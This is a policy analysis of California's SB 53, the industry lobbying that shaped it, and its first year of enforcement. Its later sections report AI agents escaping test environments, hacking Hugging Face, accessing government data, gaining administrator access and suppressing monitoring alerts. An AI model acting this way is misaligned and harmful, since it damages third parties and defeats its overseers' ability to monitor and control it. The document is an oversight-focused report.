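In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 and co-founded an AI start-up that Andreessen Horowitz funded. Even so, the group recommended more than voluntary disclosure in its report. It favoured incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation, and warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build risky models.

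On 7 July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed disclosure duties for AI developers, including a public safety framework, a report with each new model, and a ban on lying about compliance. It suggested covering only companies with annual revenue above around $100 million or annual research or capital spending above around $1 billion. Senator Scott Wiener added similar duties to SB 53 the next day. His 9 July press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said the new duties would codify voluntary commitments that leading developers had already made.

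In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a $100 million revenue threshold and cited Anthropic's proposal as a recent example of that figure. This is the best-documented link between a company's proposal and the text of SB 53. But the threshold exempted small rivals and left Anthropic covered. The committee didn't adopt the spending test, which would have covered a well-funded challenger with few sales.

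The same July amendments made the bill stricter in other ways. They mandated yearly outside audits from 2030 and required developers to report the first time a model crossed one of the danger thresholds they had set themselves. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams and concluded that the bill's goals would require third-party verification.

### What changed before the final vote

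Most of that tightening had been removed by 5 September. The amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to Wiener's communications director, quoted in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details. When San Francisco Public Press asked who had been involved in individual edits, a spokesperson for Wiener said they were unable to answer. At a hearing recorded by CalMatters, Wiener said he had worked intensively with "stakeholders including the administration".

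The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stated more directly in its September analysis that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", and it listed the changes. This shows that opponents influenced the package as a whole, but not who secured which change. The table compares the main changes with what companies and trade groups had publicly requested. "The coalition" is the California Chamber of Commerce and allied technology trade groups, which said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it.

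| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 | Public requests | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million | OpenAI wanted small developers exempt; the coalition opposed any test based on size | Weak for the increase |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Anthropic had objected to enforcement through audits in SB 1047 | Inferred |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | The coalition wanted clearer, narrower definitions | Moderate |
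| Deception by a model | Reportable outside tests | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Moderate |
| Exemptions from catastrophic risk | None for public information or federal activity | Both exempt | The coalition asked for both | Strong |
| Whistleblowing contractors | Protected | Not protected | Anthropic in 2024, the coalition in 2025 | Strong |
| Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered | Yes | No; another department makes recommendations | The coalition objected to the power | Strong |
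| Risk assessments of internal use | Published, with redactions | Confidential summaries to the state | The coalition said detailed disclosure would help attackers | Moderate |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | The coalition wanted proportionate penalties | Inferred |

The coalition's July letter matches the September text in several more details. The coalition objected to a definition of "catastrophic risk" that covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident, and the final definition mentions only a single incident. It asked that companies be able to use their existing model cards instead of a new kind of report, and SB 53 allows that. It also wanted a false statement to be a violation only if the company intended to mislead. Legislators partly met this request by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith.

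The coalition also failed to get 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, a more flexible deadline for incident reports, or wider permission to redact business information. It suggested leaving blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats out of the definition of catastrophic risk, but the law still covers extortion, theft and cyberattacks. After the September amendments, it still opposed the bill unless legislators changed it further, and it called the $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

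The $500 million threshold is the hardest change to attribute. It was in the bill by 2 September, according to the California Legislature (2025). Raising the threshold removed duties from companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, but the coalition, the governor in his veto message, and his expert group had all asked for a law based on a model's danger, regardless of its maker's size. The change is closer to what Lehane (2025) requested for OpenAI in August. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, he asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies could bear more easily, but he didn't suggest a figure.

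Lehane mainly asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 grants a small part of this request by letting the state accept an equivalent federal rule for incident reports, which the July version did not allow. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI told reporters it was pleased that California had created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government" (Fortune, 2025). This sequence suggests that OpenAI's lobbying had some effect but doesn't establish it.

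The removal of the audits matters most for oversight, but it is among the least documented changes. The coalition's letter commented on a draft that had no audit requirement, so it couldn't object to one. Anthropic's complaint about audits concerned SB 1047, a year earlier. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes heavy political pressure that summer. OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic links over the previous year. Meta had launched a political spending group, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had backed another. This shows that the industry had the means to influence legislators, but not what it asked them to do about audits.

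Some of the concessions came from the bill's supporters. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, one of them says they wanted to protect the public but took seriously the frontier labs' worries about trade secrets and unfair complaints. Supporters may have thought these worries were valid, or concluded that they couldn't pass anything stronger. Either way, companies can influence a bill without persuading legislators to vote against it.

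### What companies said and what their trade groups did

Anthropic was not on the list of registered supporters of SB 53 in July, but it was in September, after the bill was amended. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic said the bill would formalise what it and other labs already did, and stop them from cutting back on safety and disclosure to compete.

Meta and OpenAI didn't publicly oppose SB 53, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, and Meta later called it a positive step. But Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that some of these companies belonged to trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress, that urged Newsom to veto it. A company can look cooperative in public while its trade association fights the bill. But trade groups also represent other members, so their opposition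 doesn't reliably show what any one company wanted.

The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would divert developers from actual harms to hypothetical ones and burden start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, praised provisions that took account of start-ups' needs but warned that the law risked "entrenching the biggest players", according to Project Liberty (2025). The firm also objected to state laws more broadly. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the firm in September 2025 (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), argued that Congress should govern the national AI market and leave states to police harmful uses within their borders. As an investor in start-ups, the firm has good reason to worry about barriers to entry, and also an interest in fewer rules for the companies it owns.

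Companies have continued to change their positions. OpenAI, which never endorsed SB 53, asked California for more regulation in August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

### New York's retreat to California's text

The RAISE Act that New York's Legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than the final law. It banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly objected that companies could face multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after its sponsors agreed to amend it. The final version has no ban on release, and its maximum fines are a tenth of the original ones. It also omits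 the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft.

Much of the new wording came from California, so changes that companies had won there also benefited them in New York. New York lawmakers had their own reason to copy SB 53, because a common text makes a law easier to defend and to comply with. The industry did not get everything it wanted in New York either. The state kept the 72-hour deadline that Anthropic had opposed in California, and it created an office that can write new reporting rules and charge companies for its costs. If the companies had controlled the amendments, they would probably have removed the deadline and the office.

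The political pressure continued after the bill passed. In November 2025, the group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress. Targeting him could discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar bills, even if it had no effect on this one.

### Access to the drafting of the EU code

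The European Commission's AI Office began drafting its code of practice in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts. Developers of general-purpose models could comment like everyone else and were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the workshops gave developers privileged access. In its published explanation of the process, the Commission had justified the workshops by saying that the code was addressed mainly to model providers, and had promised to share minutes with the other participants. Officials need to know whether a company can carry out a proposed test, but the extra meetings also let companies explain their objections directly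 to the drafters, which a publisher or a civil rights group could not do as easily.

Some later changes suited the developers. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for them to consider, which drew protests from several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act. The chairs may have been following the act's definition, which ties systemic risk to the most capable models. Determining how much the workshops contributed would require the minutes and written submissions.

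The final code still requires more of companies than California does. They must give the AI Office their safety frameworks and, in many cases, use independent evaluators. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Their reactions suggest that developers' access did not give them control of the code, although it might have been stricter without that access.

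### Evidence from interviews and job moves

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry influences American policy. The table shows the number of interviews in which each of the most common channels of influence came up.

| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as which risks get attention | 15 |
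| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Cultural influence through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts mainly worried that AI companies' influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. The late changes to SB 53 fit the concern about weak regulation. But the counts reflect the opinions of a small, selected group, not how often each channel of influence works. An expert can see that a company sets the agenda but not know what the law would have been otherwise. The interviews also took place before SB 53 existed.

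*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites that study alongside older research with a stronger method. Yackee and Yackee (2006), for example, compared almost 1,700 public comments with the final texts of more than 30 federal rules. They found that only the comments from businesses influenced the rules. A similar comparison could be made for New York once its office starts proposing rules and taking comments.

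People also move between the organisations that study, write and follow these rules. Contributors to Carnegie's November 2026 report on SB 53 have since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. In January 2026 Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's expert group, joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

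Cuéllar's appointment came after SB 53 became law, so it can't have given Anthropic a representative in the expert group. The prospect of such a post could have made someone friendlier to the company, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, but the group's report shows no sign of that. It supported the independent checks that legislators later removed. Moves between AI companies and government matter more for how officials apply the law than for how it was written, because they can bring the state both expertise and the sympathies that Kwak describes.

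### The cartel charge of September 2026

In September 2026 the argument spread from laws to a private standards organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to create, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accused the companies of forming a cartel.

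Sacks had made a related charge in October 2025, saying Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53, which the company had supported, exempted those with revenue below $500 million. The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 was meant to crush start-ups, but a weaker defense of later proposals. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) suggested covering any developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That would include a challenger with almost no sales but a very large research budget. Such a company could build a dangerous model, so the proposal is consistent with both concern about safety and a wish to burden rivals.

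A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit supply or raise prices. If the three companies agreed to slow down, they would be limiting supply whatever their motives. But unless the agreement bound their rivals too, it would give those rivals a chance to catch up. A standards body would therefore protect the leaders mainly if governments or large customers refused to deal with companies it hadn't approved.

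Established companies in other industries have used safety standards to block competitors. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Many local governments wrote the association's code into law, so the vote kept the cheaper plastic conduit out of buildings. A plastic conduit maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against one of the steel companies. The case is a reason to check who can vote in the new standards body, whether small developers and outside experts can challenge a standard, and whether any government makes approval compulsory. It doesn't show that safety standards are usually a pretext for blocking competition.

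*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) casts some doubt on the charge by arguing that technology companies have very rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep competitors out, although large ones have used existing rules to their advantage. That is a fair starting assumption, but a plan for a new standards body run by three market leaders would be an exception if the body excluded other companies.

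### How strong is the case for capture?

Some of California's late amendments make a fairly strong case for regulatory capture under Carpenter and Moss's three-part test. The committee set out a view of the public interest in July, arguing that disclosure would work only if outsiders verified it. The September text moved away from that position and towards the industry's.

The evidence that the industry caused this shift varies by provision. There are letters requesting each of the changes on exemptions, contractors and the Attorney General's rule-making power, and according to an official analysis, the amendments as a group answered opponents' concerns. For the audits and smaller fines, that analysis is the main evidence, so industry influence is likely but harder to trace to any company.

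Newsom's role is the main reason it is hard to tell how much the companies shaped the rules. He had vetoed one bill with audits, and Wiener negotiated with his administration before the final changes. If Newsom would have rejected the July version anyway, the companies' lobbying in 2025 made less difference than the letters suggest. But he might have objected partly because of earlier lobbying. The messages between Wiener's office, the governor's staff and the companies could settle this.

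The case that companies used SB 53 to hold back rivals is much weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed exempting small developers, and the final exemption was larger than the one Anthropic suggested. The request that best fits a plan to burden smaller rivals came from the trade coalition, which wanted to replace the size test with one based on risk, but legislators refused. The coalition may have believed small developers were dangerous, or hoped a broader bill would attract more opponents and fail.

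## What did the first year of mandatory disclosure reveal?

During SB 53's first eleven months, the most alarming news about frontier AI came from a hacking victim, developers' voluntary statements and an investigation by California's Attorney General. There is no public sign that officials first learned of any of it from a filing under the law. The law did matter in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own published promises.

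### A complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, soon alleged that the release violated SB 53. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) once a model reached that level, and the group argued that OpenAI had released the model without them.

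OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company read it as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined strong hacking skills with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without help. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and it appears that no penalty followed the release.

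The Midas Project needed only two public documents, OpenAI's framework and the report that accompanied the model, and had no access to the company's files. Under SB 53, a discrepancy between the two documents could be illegal, when previously it would only have embarrassed the company.

But OpenAI wrote the rule and then cleared itself under its own interpretation, much as Honda decided for itself what counted as a written claim. OpenAI's interpretation may well be right. Without a public ruling, though, other developers don't know how literally the state will take their promises, so the safest response is to promise less or to write vaguely.

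The dispute was about whether OpenAI had prepared for a model that was good at hacking and acted against its instructions. Five months later, other OpenAI models behaved this way. OpenAI was testing them internally at the time, so a fine in February might not have prevented it.

### How the Hugging Face break-in came out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with their usual safeguards reduced. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company had never released. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the models also downloaded private code. The models worked as agents,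 copies that carry out tasks on their own, and the state later alleged that about 700 took part.

Hugging Face's automated systems detected the attack. The company announced the intrusion a week before OpenAI came forward, according to Lupa.cz's *AI agenti OpenAI "utekli" z testovacího prostředí a hackli službu Hugging Face*. OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI instead learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

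Other AI executives pressed OpenAI for details, and it promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report, released on 26 August, added the more damaging fact that a team at OpenAI had noticed by late May that models under test were reaching the internet. OpenAI conceded that it could have responded sooner to early signals, Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

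| Became public | What came out | How |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's announcement |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI's statement |
| 26 August | Models under test had reached the internet in late May | OpenAI's technical report |
| Late September | OpenAI's agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites | OpenAI's review of its models' activity |
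| 16 November | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times, according to the state | The Attorney General's lawsuit |

The attack on Hugging Face began about six weeks after the May escape, and the public did not hear about the escape for three months. A report to the state in late May might have given an official time to ask what OpenAI was doing about the problem before the attack. It might also have achieved nothing, since OpenAI's own staff, who understood the technology far better than a state office would, saw the signs and let the tests continue.

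### Why SB 53 did not require a report

State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The table covers the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

| What a developer must report | How the Hugging Face attack compares |
|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | The agents copied Hugging Face's code, and the attack injured nobody |
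| Harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The damage was nowhere near the legal minimum |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but without an injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. Either can count as a catastrophic risk only if the harm is large enough. Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. At that price, the agents would have had to destroy about 8 percent of the company's value to reach the law's $1 billion damage threshold.

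The deception clause comes closest to applying. OpenAI says its models communicated through unauthorized channels and got around the controls that isolated them. A lawyer could call that deception and argue that the test measured hacking skill and wasn't designed to make a model deceive its developer. But the clause also requires that the behaviour show a materially increased catastrophic risk, a condition legislators added shortly before the final vote. A company has 15 days to decide whether to report, and it can easily resolve such doubts in its own favour.

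The New York and Illinois laws will have the same gap, and their shorter deadlines would not matter for events that companies don't have to report. New York's office could fill the gap by issuing a rule.

Officials could also have learned of the May escape from the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that SB 53 requires. If OpenAI filed every three months from January, a summary would have been due around the end of June. But the law requires a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, so if a team sees something worrying and nobody formally assesses it, the company may have nothing to summarize. Since the summaries are secret, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI mentioned the escape or whether anyone at the Office of Emergency Services asked about it.

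### Other companies' disclosures and OpenAI's request

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. California's law did not require companies to report any of these events either.

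The timing suggests that one company's admission prompted others to check their records or reveal what they already knew. In the theory of unravelling, silence becomes more suspicious once a competitor has disclosed. But something has to prompt the first disclosure, and here it was a victim noticing the attack. If the breakout had reached no outside company, or only one with poor security, the disclosures might never have started.

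On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger security throughout a model's development.

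Other incidents also test that wording. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In October, it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California alleges that OpenAI's agents also accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

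| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under OpenAI's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes |
| Access to Australian government data | Probably not | Yes, if the data were confidential |
| Unexpected activity on US government websites | Probably not | Only if it could have got past security controls and exposed confidential information |
| Administrator access to OpenAI's own systems | Only if it meets the deception clause | No, because the systems were not a third party's |
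| Suppression of monitoring alerts | Only if it meets the deception clause | Not without a danger to a third party's information |

OpenAI's definition would therefore have covered the event that embarrassed it but left out some of the warning signs regulators might most want to see. For example, an agent that disables its developer's monitoring is dangerous even if it hasn't yet attacked anyone.

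A narrow definition makes sense because a state office could otherwise be overwhelmed by reports of trivial software faults. OpenAI may also have wanted to influence a change it now expected legislators to make. Its proposal would still expand the law, and the duty to monitor would stop companies from avoiding reports by barely watching their models.

### The Attorney General's investigation and lawsuit

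In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. On 30 September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also says that the department was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

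Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two older legal grounds unrelated to SB 53's definition of an incident. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. He also alleges that the testing was a public nuisance, which California law defines as harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

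Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. "Losing control" could mean anything from an unplanned connection to a break-in, so the total gives little indication of how serious most of the cases were.

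OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. It also denied stonewalling the state, saying it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

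The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities the state named, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum fine for a single breach. But courts can count violations in other ways. They counted many thousands of misleading communications separately when California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

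A court order could matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, thinks a judge could make OpenAI improve its monitoring. He also thinks discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that the public may never see that evidence if the case settles before trial.

### Investigations compared with routine reports

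The figure of 80 is the best evidence so far that an investigation can uncover information that SB 53's reports miss. An investigator can ask about every escape, whether or not it hurt anyone, while a company filing an incident report discloses only what the statute requires. Officials can also subpoena the original documents instead of relying on the company's summary.

The investigation has not given the state a full account of what happened either. In its complaint, the California Department of Justice says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state says it still lacks details of the full set of incidents. OpenAI denies being uncooperative, and a company facing several investigations has legitimate reasons to be careful about what it hands over. The lawsuit came 118 days after OpenAI's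 public admission. At the rate METR estimates, AI time horizons would have more than doubled in that time.

Investigators also need a reason to start. Bonta's investigation began after Hugging Face and OpenAI had gone public. So did an industry-wide inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and a demand for information from 15 other states, which the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes. Routine reports are supposed to provide that first warning. With a broader definition of an incident, the state could have received reports of escapes as they happened and saved its subpoenas for escapes that looked serious or reports that looked incomplete.

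The lawsuit could make companies more reluctant to disclose voluntarily. Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's own published reports, including its findings about agents that disabled monitoring. A company that had looked less carefully or published less would have given him less evidence. Under the economic theory of self-reporting, those who come forward should face a lower penalty, but neither the Unfair Competition Law nor public nuisance law guarantees one. The lack of a guarantee is a reason to make reporting compulsory, so that a candid company isn't the only one at risk, but it doesn't follow that candour should excuse whatever the company reports.

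The state could also challenge OpenAI's public assurances. If a company says it constantly monitors its agents but doesn't, the claim may be deceptive even when SB 53 doesn't require the company to report the resulting incident. Frameworks and transparency reports contain many such claims, so SB 53 may help the state most by supporting lawsuits under other laws.

### How complete are the filings?

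The public doesn't know how many critical safety incidents companies have reported to California. The Legislature exempted incident reports from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first annual summary until 2027. Even an accurate summary could be misleading, because under the present definition of a critical safety incident, it could list none for a year in which one company lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

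Researchers also don't yet have a good measure of whether the law has improved what companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 is a useful baseline from just before the law took effect. The average company scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the 2025 index used some different questions and included new companies. To measure the law's effect, researchers would need to score the same companies on the same questions again, preferably alongside developers that the law doesn't cover.

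An index of this kind measures whether a company publishes information, not whether the information is true. A developer could earn a point for describing how it monitors its models and keep the point even if the monitoring failed. That is roughly what happened at OpenAI. According to NPR, the company admitted after the July attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Readers could not have learned this from the company's published documents.

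European officials have stronger powers to check what developers disclose. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion. Under the EU's code of practice, companies should also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if it injures nobody.

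But the European rules may not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI blamed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market and exempts testing before that point. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved in parts of the incident, which might give the AI Office a way to investigate. The office does not appear to have announced a fine or a formal order against any frontier developer in its first four months with these powers. That is too short a time to judge it, since California took about as long to bring a case against one company.

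### California's plans for stronger rules

On 18 September California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories, requiring checks of the companies' filings, and mandating a "kill switch" for frontier models. It also had to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". That wording would cover incidents inside a company's own network, which OpenAI's proposal leaves out.

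The agency's recommendations went further than the order. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, proposes that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

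Under these proposals, companies could no longer satisfy the law by promising little, and officials could act on alarming reports. The main difficulty would be agreeing on the standards.

Supporters of disclosure can claim some credit for this change. SB 53 had already created the frameworks and reports that Newsom now wants independent experts to verify. It had also created a reporting channel that legislators can widen by amending a definition. Strengthening an existing law is easier than passing a new one. AI companies' public disclosures also did much to change the politics, though the law hadn't required the most important ones.

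The evidence that events drove the change is stronger. In the order, Newsom cited the recent hacks and apparent attempts to use AI to make bioweapons as reasons to act, and did not mention anything officials had learned from SB 53 filings. He signed it 59 days after OpenAI's announcement. Most of the ideas in the order were not new. Bommasani and colleagues had already recommended independent evaluation, and some other measures were in SB 1047, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes.

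Senator Scott Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to report a model that acted in ways nobody had requested, or a critical failure of their controls, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was killed or injured. The attack on Hugging Face would have been much more likely to qualify, and the May escape might have too. On this view, California lost two years by choosing the milder law, although nobody can know whether officials would have used an early report well.

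The record so far is mixed on whether a mild disclosure law protects companies from stricter rules. The law did not stop Newsom from returning to ideas he had rejected, but it took a series of hacks and public alarm to make him do so. The November proposals still need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the Legislature and his successor will decide how many become law.

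## Do the disclosure laws keep new AI developers out?

So far, the laws probably keep out very few new developers. Their heavier duties apply to only a handful of companies, and training a frontier model costs far more than reporting on one. The laws are more likely to become a barrier later, as more models pass a fixed computing threshold and customers ask exempt companies for the documents the laws require from others.

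### How many companies the laws cover

Published counts differ, partly because companies often don't reveal how much computing power they use. The research group Epoch AI estimates the amount from details such as a model's size, training data and hardware, or from benchmark scores if those details are missing. The table uses Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025.

| Company | Model | Estimated computing power, as a multiple of 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million? |
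|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3 | 4.6 | Yes, with affiliates |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 (speculative) | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth (still in training) | 0.52 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably above 0.1 | Yes, through its parent |
| Z.ai | GLM-4-Plus | 0.36 | Irrelevant below the computing threshold |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 0.21 | Irrelevant below the computing threshold |

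On these estimates, only xAI and Anthropic met both tests. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above the threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), which would make xAI and OpenAI the covered companies. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to raise GPT-4.5 from 0.64 to 1.4 times the threshold.

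Brookings's estimate of five to eight companies seems to rest more on revenue than on computing power, since the same article says no existing model had reached 10^26 operations. That claim doesn't fit Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3, which came out in February 2025.

Companies' behaviour is a useful check on whether the laws keep new developers out. Anthropic has published a framework to comply with SB 53, and xAI published one dated 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect.

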